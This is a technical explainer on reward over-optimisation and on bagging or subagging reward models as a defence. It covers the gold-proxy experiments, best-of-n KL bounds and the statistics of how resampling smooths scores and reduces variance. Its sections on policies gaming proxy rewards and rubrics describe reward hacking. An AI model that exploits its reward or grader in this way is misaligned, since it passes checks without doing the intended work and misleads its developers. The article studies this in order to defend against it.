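# Bootstrap aggregation of reward models as a defence against reward over-optimisation

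## What are reward over-optimisation and bagging?

Reward over-optimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model, or another learned agent, to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers often collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict those judgements with a numerical score. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The score is a proxy for the gold reward, which is the reward they actually want to raise. Optimising the proxy usually improves the gold reward at first, but if the optimisation goes on long enough, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

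Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older statistical method that fits the same learner to many random resamples of a data set and averages the predictions. This tends to stabilise a learner whose output changes a lot when the data change a little. A bagged reward model averages many reward models, each fitted to its own resample of the human comparisons. The averaging is meant to leave a policy fewer errors to exploit.

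### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The data are N comparisons. Each consists of a prompt x, a response y_w that the annotator preferred and a response y_l that the annotator rejected. The standard recipe, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out in full, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ as

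P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where r is an unobserved reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Developers replace r by a neural network r̂, typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, and choose its weights by maximum likelihood. That means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

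L(r̂) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln σ( r̂(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r̂(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ) ).

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt does not change the loss. It also depends on r̂ only at the responses in the data set. The network extrapolates the scores of all other responses, and a policy soon produces such responses during optimisation.

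### Optimising a policy against the score

The simplest method leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n, one draws n responses from a reference policy π_ref and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure of how far this moves the output away from the reference policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy π, of ln(π/π_ref), in units of nats. For best-of-n the standard formula is

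D = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. It follows from an argument about ranks. Give each response its rank u among everything the reference policy might produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses yields the formula.

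Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close when every response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates, which is often the case for long free-text answers. Mroueh (2024) derived the same bound in a more general setting in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

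Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is to maximise

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the coefficient λ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. (Most papers write β for this coefficient.) The policy that solves the problem exactly has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r̂(x, y)/λ). This shows how sharply optimisation can amplify an error. With λ = 0.1, a response whose score is one point too high becomes about 22,000 times likelier relative to its competitors than it should be. A smaller λ lets the policy travel further, which amounts to a larger KL budget D.

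### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring over-optimisation is expensive if people have to judge the responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They sampled pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back 10% of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

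Two short formulas fitted the results. With d = √D, the mean gold reward relative to the starting policy was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak of the best-of-n curve at d = α/(2β) and that of the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-n formula also passed a proper test. Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold score well.

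Larger proxies had smaller β, so the harm set in later. Proxies trained on more comparisons also held up better, which counts against very small resamples. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a given D corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The KL penalty gave no more protection than early stopping, because it did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

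One of their sample questions is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy selects "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selects a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which has a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. A response's overstatement is its proxy score minus its gold score, here 1.23. At n = 30,000, the proxy selects an answer about potholes that the gold model rates above the sponge. Single questions like this one follow the fitted curves much less cleanly than averages over many questions do. The gold model is also fallible, and the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

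Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which can hold among the training responses and fail for the very long ones that optimisation produces. Independent noise in the proxy would not explain the fall if both the gold reward and the noise were normally distributed. They show that the expected gold reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but at a constant rate, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), so selecting for a higher proxy score would never reduce it.

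Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, and found that quality again rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Some runs with large budgets peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Averaging reward models does not directly help here because these methods have no separate reward model.

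By 2026 developers had moved much of training away from learned reward models. Microsoft AI (2026) rewards its MAI-Thinking-1 model with answer checkers and test suites in mathematics, science and code. For open-ended tasks, a language model often grades each response against a written rubric, a practice that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) examine in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. DeepSeek has dropped conventional scalar reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Learned reward models still have uses, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, best-of-n selection and data filtering, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, end training with reinforcement learning on a preference reward, which is meant to capture open-ended quality that no exact checker can measure.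 They run this stage last because they see a real risk that the policy will game the reward. Policies can game rubrics too. In the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weak graders produced large gains in training reward that a panel of three stronger judges did not confirm.

### Breiman's algorithm

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, defined bagging for any procedure that turns a data set into a predictor. For a reward model and N comparisons, the steps are these:

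1. Draw N comparisons at random from the data set, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Fit a reward model r̂_b to this resample, in the same way as one would fit it to the full data set.
3. Repeat both steps, with fresh draws, until there are B reward models.
4. Score each response by the average, r̄(x, y) = (1/B) Σ_b r̂_b(x, y).

(For predictors that output a class, Breiman takes a plurality vote in place of the average.)

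Breiman argues that bagging helps most when the fitting procedure is unstable, meaning that small changes in the training data can change the predictor a lot. Suppose we fit a predictor to each of many independent data sets and average their predictions. At any fixed input, the mean squared error of the individual predictors equals the squared error of their average plus their variance around it. The average is therefore at least as accurate as a typical single predictor, and it improves most when the predictors differ most. In practice there is only one data set, so bagging uses resamples in place of new ones. Resamples are an imperfect substitute, and bagging can slightly increase the error of a stable procedure.

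Breiman's experiments fit this account. Bagging cut the error rate of classification trees by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set, and the squared error of regression trees by 21% to 46%. It did not improve nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are stable. Breiman counted neural networks among the unstable procedures, which makes reward models plausible candidates for bagging. But his guarantee covers average error on inputs chosen independently of the predictor, whereas optimising a policy against a reward model shifts the inputs towards those with high scores.

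### Resample size and ensemble size

The ensemble size B is the number of reward models in the average, and the resample size m is the number of comparisons each model receives. Breiman set m = N, so the resample fraction m/N was 1. Increasing B removes the randomness from drawing only some of the possible resamples, but the returns diminish quickly. In Breiman's test on one simulated classification problem, the error rate fell from 29.1% for a single tree to 21.8% with B = 10 and 19.4% with B = 25, and was 19.3% with both B = 50 and B = 100. Changing m changes the average that a large ensemble converges to, so increasing B cannot make up for a badly chosen m.

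Breiman said little about the resample size, m. A reader had objected that resamples of size N leave out much of the data, so he tried m = 2N and found no improvement. He did not report trying m smaller than N, the range that matters for smoothing.

A bootstrap sample omits some of the data because it is drawn with replacement. The probability that a given comparison is not selected is 1 − 1/N in a single draw and (1 − 1/N)^N across N draws, which approaches 1/e, about 36.8%, as N grows. A bootstrap sample of size N therefore contains on average about 63.2% of the distinct comparisons, some of them more than once. With the 90,000 training comparisons of Gao and colleagues, that would be roughly 56,900. For a sample of size m, the expected share is about 1 − e^(−m/N), or 39% for m = N/2 and 86% for m = 2N. At m = N, any two members of an ensemble have about 40% of the full data set in common.

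Subagging is the variant of bagging that samples without replacement. Each member receives m distinct comparisons, which is a share m/N of the data set. The sample size m must be smaller than N, because at m = N every member would receive the whole data set and the members would differ only through the randomness of training.

### What bagging might remove

Christiano and colleagues already fitted reward models to bootstrap samples in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The hope is that many exploitable peaks in a fitted reward come from sampling error, which is error that would change with a new draw of the training data. For example, a few unusual comparisons might lead r̂ to score some odd family of responses far too highly, while another data set of the same size would probably have produced peaks elsewhere. If the resamples imitate this variation well enough,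 the ensemble members will disagree about the odd responses, and their average will have a lower peak than a single fit.

Averaging would not remove other errors. If annotators consistently favoured long answers over better short ones, that preference would run through the whole data set and practically every resample. The members would all score long answers too highly, and so would their average. This is common error, which neither a larger B nor a different way of drawing the resamples would remove from the data. Rafailov and colleagues give two standard explanations of over-optimisation, which are that the reward model has learned spurious correlations and that its scores for unfamiliar responses are unreliable. Spurious correlations are likely to be mostly common error. Errors in scoring unfamiliar responses could be common or not, since networks fitted to different resamples may extrapolate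 differently or may all go wrong in the same direction.

Bagging does not automatically reduce even sampling error. A comparison is missing from about a third of the resamples of size N, but it appears twice or more in others, and on average it appears once. Bagging therefore does not reduce the average weight of the comparisons that produce a peak. If the fitted score changed in proportion to that weight, a large ensemble would reproduce the original peak at full height.

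## In what sense does bagging make an estimator smooth?

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, give the sample mean as the simplest example of an estimator that responds in proportion to the weight of each data point. Bagging leaves it unchanged, because the average of all the resample means is the mean of the original data. Any effect of bagging must therefore come from the part of a fitted score that does not respond in proportion to the weight of each comparison.

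For a fixed prompt and response, let θ be the score that a reward model gives the response after training. θ is then a function of the training comparisons z₁, …, z_N. RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, treat a decision tree's prediction at a fixed input in the same way. θ is smooth if it changes gradually, rather than jumping, as the comparisons change. This is different from smoothness across responses with the data held fixed.

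### Influence functions and the von Mises expansion

A derivative with respect to the data needs arbitrarily small changes in the data. One cannot add a thousandth of a comparison, but one can change a comparison's weight. Let F be a probability distribution over comparisons. The actual data set corresponds to the distribution F_N, which gives each of its N comparisons a weight of 1/N. Now treat the score as a function θ(F) of the distribution, move a small share s of the probability onto one comparison z, and differentiate:

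ψ₁(z) = d/ds θ( (1 − s)F + s·δ_z ) at s = 0,

where δ_z is the distribution that always returns z. Statisticians call ψ₁ the influence function. It measures how fast the score rises as z gains weight. The second-order influence function ψ₂(z, z′) comes from moving a share s₁ onto z and a share s₂ onto z′ and differentiating once in each. It measures how far the influence of z depends on the weight of z′.

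The von Mises expansion is the Taylor series built from these derivatives. For another distribution G, with Z and Z′ drawn independently from it,

θ(G) = θ(F) + E_G ψ₁(Z) + ½ E_G ψ₂(Z, Z′) + …,

and the term of order c carries the factor 1/c!.

As a check, suppose each data point is a number, F has mean μ, and θ(F) = μ². Then ψ₁(z) = 2μ(z − μ) and ψ₂(z, z′) = 2(z − μ)(z′ − μ), and all higher orders are zero. If G has mean ν, the series adds up to μ² + 2μ(ν − μ) + (ν − μ)², which equals ν². A statistic that jumps has no such expansion at the jump, because the first derivative does not exist there.

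### The Hoeffding decomposition

There is another way to split a statistic, which uses averages in place of derivatives and so works for rough statistics too. Take m independent draws Z₁, …, Z_m from F and a score θ(Z₁, …, Z_m) that does not depend on their order. Hold some of the points fixed and average over the rest:

g₀ = E θ(Z₁, …, Z_m),

g₁(z) = E θ(z, Z₂, …, Z_m),

g₂(z, z′) = E θ(z, z′, Z₃, …, Z_m).

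The first two orders of the decomposition are then

h₁(z) = g₁(z) − g₀,

h₂(z, z′) = g₂(z, z′) − g₁(z) − g₁(z′) + g₀.

The main effect h₁ is the average change in the score when z is one of the m points. The pair term h₂ is the joint effect of z and z′ beyond the sum of their main effects. If two comparisons both favour a rare phrase, and either one is enough to teach the model to reward it, then h₂ is negative for that pair, since the second comparison adds little once the first is present. For c points, h_c is the sum of g over all subsets of the points, where each term is added if the number of points left out is even and subtracted if it is odd.

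Adding everything up gives back the original score:

θ(Z₁, …, Z_m) = g₀ + Σ_i h₁(Z_i) + Σ_{i<j} h₂(Z_i, Z_j) + … + h_m(Z₁, …, Z_m).

This is the Hoeffding decomposition, also known as the Efron-Stein ANOVA decomposition. It holds for any score that does not depend on the order of its data, because all the partial averages cancel except the last, which is θ itself. Each term averages to zero over any one of its arguments, so the terms are uncorrelated. The number of points in a term, c, is its interaction order. The functions h_c depend on m, unlike the influence functions of θ(F), which do not involve a sample size.

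### The expansion of a bagged score

Write θ_m(F) for the expected score when the learner receives m comparisons drawn independently from F. With F = F_N, this is bagging with resample size m and an unlimited number of ensemble members. Buja and Stuetzle (2018), in *Smoothing Effects of Bagging*, proved that θ_m always has a von Mises expansion, even if θ itself jumps. The expansion is exact, it stops at order m, and its influence functions are

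ψ_c(z₁, …, z_c) = m!/(m − c)! · h_c(z₁, …, z_c) for c ≤ m, and 0 for c > m.

The first order already contains the idea of the proof. Suppose each of the m draws returns z with probability s and otherwise comes from F. The chance that z never appears is (1 − s)^m, and the chance that it appears exactly once is m·s·(1 − s)^(m−1). All other outcomes carry a factor s² or higher. The expected score is therefore

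(1 − s)^m g₀ + m·s·(1 − s)^(m−1) g₁(z) + terms in s² and higher,

which is a polynomial in s whatever the learner does. Its derivative at s = 0 is m(g₁(z) − g₀), or m·h₁(z).

The general case follows the same route:

1. Move a share s_i of the probability onto z_i, for i = 1, …, c, and leave the remaining 1 − Σs_i distributed as in F.
2. Discard every outcome in which some z_i appears twice. It carries a factor s_i², which vanishes after one differentiation in s_i at zero.
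3. Pick a subset of ν of the c special comparisons and let each appear once. They can occupy the m places in m!/(m − ν)! ways, so this subset contributes m!/(m − ν)! · (1 − Σs_i)^(m−ν) · g_ν, times the product of its own ν shares.
4. Differentiate once in every s_i and set them all to zero. The ν shares turn into ones. The other c − ν derivatives act on the power and produce (−1)^(c−ν) · (m − ν)!/(m − c)!, so that the contribution becomes (−1)^(c−ν) · m!/(m − c)! · g_ν.
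5. Sum over all subsets. The factor m!/(m − c)! is the same for each, and the alternating sum of the g's is the definition of h_c.

For c > m, the expected score is a polynomial of total degree at most m in the shares, so differentiating it more than m times gives zero.

Dividing by c! turns the factor m!/(m − c)! into a binomial coefficient, and the whole expansion reads

θ_m(G) = Σ_{c=0}^{m} C(m, c) · E_G h_c(Z₁, …, Z_c).

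Averaging both sides of the Hoeffding decomposition over draws from G is a quicker way to confirm that there is no remainder, because the decomposition is an identity. The decomposition has C(m, c) terms of order c, all with the same average.

When G is the actual data set, the averages include repeated points such as h₂(z₁, z₁), because a resample drawn with replacement can contain the same comparison twice. At m = N, the unbagged score uses the same functions h_c, but only at distinct points.

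The m-bagged version of the squared mean is μ² + v/m, where v is the variance of F. By the theorem, its pair term is 2(1 − 1/m)(z − μ)(z′ − μ), slightly smaller than without bagging, and its first-order term gains ((z − μ)² − v)/m. Buja and Stuetzle, in *Observations on Bagging*, found the same shift from pair terms to single-point terms for a broad class of statistics. Bagging changes very little when the statistic is already smooth, as it is here; with m = 1,000, the pair term shrinks by only 0.1%.

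### Why smaller resamples smooth more

As one data distribution is gradually mixed into another, the m-bagged score changes as a polynomial of degree at most m in the mixing proportion. With m = 1 the polynomial is a straight line, because the bagged score is an average of scores fitted to single comparisons. With m = 2 it is at most a parabola. Buja and Stuetzle treat an estimator with a shorter expansion as smoother, and conclude that a smaller m smooths more.

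They also give a more visual reason. Small resamples differ more from the full data set than large ones, so the average covers a wider neighbourhood of data sets, much as a wider bandwidth blurs an image more. They point out that their theorem depends only on the length of the series, not on this picture. The picture is more useful, though, for seeing how much smoothing a given m provides.

Consider a statistic that equals 1 if the sample mean exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. The data points might be +1 when the longer of two answers won and −1 when it lost, so that the statistic switches a bonus for length on or off. It jumps as the sample mean crosses zero. A resample of size m has a mean that is roughly normal around the full-sample mean, with standard deviation s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the data. The bagged statistic is the share of resamples with a positive mean:

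θ_m ≈ Φ( √m · mean / s ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The jump has become a ramp, whose slope at zero is √m/(s√(2π)). With s = 1 that is about 4.0 for m = 100 and 2.0 for m = 25, so quartering the resample size halves the slope.

| Sample mean | Unbagged | Bagged, m = 100 | Bagged, m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
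| 0 | 0 (jumps just above) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Suppose the data set has 100 points and an annotator changes one verdict from −1 to +1. The sample mean rises by 0.02. If this moves the mean across zero, the unbagged statistic jumps from 0 to 1, while the bagged one rises by about 0.08 with m = 100 and 0.04 with m = 25. The smoother version, with m = 25, also responds less to good evidence. When the sample mean is 0.2, two standard errors above zero, it gives only 0.84.

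The same example shows why the length of the expansion is a poor measure of smoothness. With m = 90,000, the bagged statistic climbs from 0.025 to 0.975 as the sample mean moves from about −0.0065 to 0.0065. For most purposes this is a step, yet its expansion is finite and exact. Its slope at zero is about 120, whereas Bernstein's inequality for polynomials would allow a slope of up to 45,000 at degree 90,000. For resample sizes in the thousands, the degree of the expansion therefore rules out very little. The amount of smoothing depends on the sizes of the individual terms.

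Whether a ramp is wide enough depends on how much the sample mean would vary across new datasets, which is about s/√N. Bühlmann and Yu worked out the least stable case, where the true mean sits exactly at the threshold. The unbagged statistic is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4 however much data one collects. With m = N, the bagged statistic is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its variance is 1/12. More data do not reduce this variance, because at m = N the ramp narrows at the same rate as the noise. A smaller m/N makes the ramp wider relative to the noise.

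*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) extended this to choosing between two statistical models that are both wrong and fit equally well. Ordinary Bayesian model selection puts nearly all its probability on one of them, and either is equally likely to be chosen. In large samples, the bagged probability behaves like Φ(√(m/N) · W), where W is a standard normal variable, and it converges to 1/2 if m/N shrinks to zero while m still grows faster than √N. A similar choice arises in reward modelling when the comparisons support two explanations about equally well, for example that annotators like detail or that they like length. If training commits to one explanation, a slightly different data set could lead it to the other, and a bagged reward model would blend the two. This is an analogy, since neither result covers neural networks.

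Bagging helps most when a predictor has jumps. Bühlmann and Yu found that bagging a continuous predictor with a kink smoothed the kink but hardly improved accuracy. How much a reward model gains from bagging therefore depends on how abruptly its training switches between different fits.

### Random seeds and finite ensembles

The proof requires a learner whose output does not depend on the order of its data. Neural-network training does not meet this requirement, because stochastic gradient descent visits the comparisons in a particular sequence and starts from random weights. Defining θ as the average score over all random seeds, including the seed that shuffles the data, removes this dependence, and the theorem then applies to the average. In practice, each ensemble member should get its own seed, so that one average covers both the resamples and the seeds.

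The smoothing result also assumes an unlimited ensemble. With B members, the bagged threshold statistic can take only the values 0, 1/B, 2/B and so on, so for a fixed set of resamples it is still a step function, usually with steps of height 1/B. RoyChowdhury and Lam find that B must grow faster than N/m for the noise from a finite ensemble to become negligible beside the sampling error of the data. Their guarantee covers only resample sizes m that grow more slowly than the fourth root of N, which is about 17 for 90,000 comparisons.

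### What happens when one comparison is removed?

A different kind of theorem avoids expansions altogether and bounds the effect of deleting a comparison. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, consider any learner whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. It may be as erratic as one likes, it may depend on the order of its data, and the data need not be a random sample. Let r̄ be the bagged score of a response, r̄₋ᵢ the bagged score without comparison i, and p the probability that a resample contains a given comparison. For an unlimited ensemble their result implies

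(1/N) Σᵢ (r̄ − r̄₋ᵢ)² ≤ 1/(4(N − 1)) · p/(1 − p),

the form in which Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, restate it. With subagging, p is simply m/N. With replacement it is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m.

Deleting comparison i amounts to keeping only the resamples that omit it. The average then changes by the covariance between a member's score and the presence of i in its resample, divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability that a resample contains i. The presences of different comparisons are almost uncorrelated, so a score cannot be strongly correlated with many of them. The squared covariances therefore add up to little more than p(1 − p) times the variance of the members' scores, which is at most 1/4 for scores between 0 and 1.

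For N = 90,000 the bound works out as follows, with scores still between 0 and 1.

| Resampling | p | Typical (root-mean-square) change is at most | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagging, m = 0.9N | 0.90 | 0.0050 | 0.90 |
| With replacement, m = N | 0.63 | 0.0022 | 0.63 |
| Subagging, m = N/2 | 0.50 | 0.0017 | 0.50 |
| Subagging, m = N/10 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |

The bound for standard bagging is a little higher than for half-size subagging, but the two should behave almost identically. Buja and Stuetzle showed for a class of smooth statistics, and found in simulations with regression trees, that subagging with a fraction a of the data matches resampling with replacement at a fraction a/(1 − a). Half-size subagging thus corresponds to m = N, which is standard bagging.

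The typical change is for a comparison removed at random. With half-size subagging, at most 2.8% of the comparisons, about 2,500, can each move a given response's score by more than 0.01, and at most about 100 can each move it by more than 0.05. This holds for every response, however unlike the training data it is. But the most influential comparison can move the score much more, up to the limit p in the last column. Soloff and colleagues show that a learner reaches this limit if it outputs 1 when the test input was in its training data and 0 otherwise. If an odd comparison creates a peak of height 1 in every member that trains on it, and no peak in the others, the bagged peak has height p, so only small resamples flatten it much.

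No substantially better average bound is possible without assumptions about the learner. Soloff and colleagues prove this for subagging, using the example of a threshold rule that outputs 1 when a resample contains more than its expected share of certain marked points.

They also tested the guarantee in simulations, using half-size subagging with 10,000 members. Logistic regression with 500 data points and 200 input variables was highly unstable on its own and stable after subagging. With 1,000 data points it was already stable, and subagging kept it about as stable even though each member, trained on 500 points, was unstable. The instability of a small neural network with one hidden layer slightly exceeded the theoretical limit when the network was trained once, and subagging reduced it. All of these models were much smaller than a language-model reward model.

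Two conditions of the theorem fit reward models poorly. The first is that outputs are bounded, whereas a reward score can be any real number. Soloff and colleagues handle this by replacing the range of 1 with twice the standard deviation of the members' scores across resamples, after averaging over seeds. If that standard deviation is 0.5 points, the figures in the table's third column apply unchanged, in points. But members trained on less data will often disagree more, so with unbounded scores a smaller m may improve stability less than the factor p/(1 − p) suggests.

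The other condition is that the ensemble is unlimited. For a finite ensemble of B members, the theorem adds √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) to the permitted change, where δ′ is the extra share of comparisons that may exceed this larger limit. With B = 10 and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 0.94, almost the entire range of the score. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 88,000 members. The theorem therefore does not establish that a ten-member ensemble is stable, though it may well be in practice.

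A stable reward model can also be useless. One that gives every response the same score is perfectly stable, as Barber and Samworth note for learners in general. They leave open how much fidelity to the original learner each kind of ensembling loses in gaining stability. Common error can be just as stable, because deleting one comparison hardly changes a bias that nearly all the comparisons share.

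## How does the resample size change variance and bias?

The stability bound covers the effect of removing one comparison, whereas sampling error comes from redrawing the whole dataset. For subagging, the variance of that error has an exact formula, which applies to one fixed response at a time and does not require the learner to be smooth.

### The variance of a subagged score

Take the Hoeffding decomposition of a score fitted to m comparisons, and let V_c be the variance of the term h_c for a single group of c comparisons. The terms are uncorrelated and there are C(m, c) of them at order c, so one ensemble member has variance

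Var(member) = Σ_{c=1}^{m} C(m, c) · V_c.

An unlimited subagged ensemble averages the scores fitted to all possible subsets of size m. The term for a particular group of c comparisons enters a member's score only if the member's subset contains the whole group. The share of subsets that do is

γ_c = m/N · (m − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (m − c + 1)/(N − c + 1),

which is the product of (m − j)/(N − j) for j = 0 to c − 1. Each order-c term therefore has weight γ_c in the ensemble average. The data set contains C(N, c) such groups, so order c contributes γ_c² · C(N, c) · V_c to the variance. Because γ_c · C(N, c) equals C(m, c), this gives

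Var(ensemble) = Σ_{c=1}^{m} γ_c · C(m, c) · V_c.

So each order keeps a fraction γ_c of the variance it has in a single member. No factor in the product exceeds m/N, so γ_c is at most (m/N)^c. This bound is loose when c is close to m. For example, with N = 10 and m = 5, γ₅ is 0.004, while (1/2)⁵ is 0.031. For large data sets and low orders, the bound is close to γ_c. With N = 90,000, the exact factors are within half a percent of the values below.

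| Order c | m/N = 0.632 | m/N = 0.5 | m/N = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.250 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

This formula is classical, although Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging*, present it as the first of its kind. A subagged score is an average of some function of m data points over all subsets of that size, which Hoeffding in 1948 called a U-statistic. Nikoo, Zhang and Leung (2026), in *Sharp upper and lower bounds on the variance of U-statistics*, write the variance of a U-statistic as the sum of C(m, c)²/C(N, c) · V_c and call this a standard result. This is the same formula, because C(m, c)/C(N, c) is γ_c. Minsker (2022), in *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants*, also lists it among well-known identities,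 and *Asymptotic Distributions and Rates of Convergence for Random Forests via Generalized U-statistics* (2019) had already used the decomposition for random forests. Su and colleagues add an interpretation of the formula as a filter that suppresses high orders, and they try to derive the best resample size from it.

The table assumes an ensemble with infinitely many members. An ensemble of B members trained on independently drawn subsets keeps a fraction γ_c + (1 − γ_c)/B of a single member's variance at order c. For B = 10 and m = N/10, this fraction is 0.19 at order one, 0.11 at order two and about 0.10 at every higher order. A ten-member ensemble cannot remove more than 90% of a member's variance at any order, however small the subsets are.

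### Comparison with a model trained on all the data

The factor γ_c compares the ensemble with one of its own members, which is trained on only m comparisons. To decide whether to bag, developers need to compare the ensemble with a single model trained on all N comparisons. A member trained on fewer comparisons usually has a higher variance than that model, and this can cancel the whole reduction from averaging.

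Bagging leaves a sample mean unchanged, so its variance doesn't depend on the resample size m. If the data have variance s², the mean of m points has variance s²/m, all of it first-order. Subagging multiplies this by m/N, which gives s²/N for any m.

The resample size m can also cancel out of the higher-order terms. For the square of a sample mean, the pair terms contribute about 2s⁴/m² to a member's variance. Multiplying by γ₂, which is roughly (m/N)², gives about 2s⁴/N², again the value for the full data set. When the order-c part of a member's variance falls roughly as 1/m^c, as it does for smooth statistics of this kind, subagging leaves the variance almost unchanged.

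Let v(m) be the variance of a single model trained on m of the N comparisons. By the bounds of Nikoo and colleagues, the ensemble's variance is at most (m/N) · v(m), a case that goes back to Hoeffding. Subagging is therefore certain to reduce variance relative to the full-data model if v(m) falls more slowly than 1/m. If v(m) fell like 1/√m, for example, half-size subagging would leave at most 71% of the full-data model's variance, and subagging with a tenth of the data would leave at most 32%.

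At the opposite extreme from the sample mean is a predictor that memorises. Suppose the training labels are pure noise with variance s², and the predictor copies the label of the training point closest to the test input. Its variance is s² however much data it has. Now subag it with fraction a = m/N. The closest of all N points determines a member's prediction whenever the subset contains it, which has probability a. The second closest does so when the subset contains it but not the closest, with probability about a(1 − a), and so on down the ranking. Adding up the squares of these weights gives, for large m and N,

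Var(ensemble) = s² · a/(2 − a).

Bagging leaves a fraction a/(2 − a) of the original variance, which is 46% at a = 0.632, 33% at a = 0.5 and 5% at a = 0.1. The coefficients in the expansion a/(2 − a) = a/2 + a²/4 + a³/8 + … are the shares of the predictor's variance at each interaction order: half at order one, a quarter at order two and an eighth at order three. Memorising noise evidently does not require high interaction orders. Small resamples are effective here because a single predictor's variance does not fall as its data set grows.

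A reward model probably lies somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, one could train models on disjoint subsets of several sizes and measure how quickly their disagreement falls as the subsets grow.

### Bias and the best resample size for a smooth statistic

Averaging the scores of models trained on different subsets does not change the expected score, so a subagged ensemble with m = N/10 has the same bias as a single model trained on a tenth of the data.

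Buja and Stuetzle worked out the resulting trade-off for sums of U-statistics of fixed order. They measure the strength of bagging by a quantity g, which is N/m for resampling with replacement and N/m − 1 without. (It is unrelated to the partial averages g₀, g₁ and g₂ of the Hoeffding decomposition.) A larger g means a smaller resample, and g = 0 means no bagging. Up to terms of order 1/N³, bagging changes the variance by

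2 · S_Var · g / N²

and the squared bias by

S_Bias · (g² + 2g) / N²,

where S_Var and S_Bias are constants that depend on the statistic and the distribution of the data.

The squared bias is quadratic in g because, if the unbagged estimate has a bias of about δ/N, bagging adds roughly another gδ/N. The squared bias therefore rises from δ²/N² to (1 + g)²δ²/N², except in cases such as linear statistics, where δ is zero. With standard bagging, g is 1 and the bias doubles. *On bagging and nonlinear estimation* (Friedman and Hall, 2007) gives the exact factor by which the bias grows for the squared mean as 2 − 1/N.

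Bagging usually lowers variance, but S_Var can be positive, which means that bagging raises it. For example, bagging the squared mean adds approximately the sample variance divided by the resample size m. If the data are positive and skewed to the right, samples with a high mean also tend to have a high variance. The added term is then usually larger when the original estimate is larger, so the bagged estimate varies more than the original.

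Mean squared error is variance plus squared bias, so its change is

[ S_Bias · g² + 2(S_Var + S_Bias) · g ] / N².

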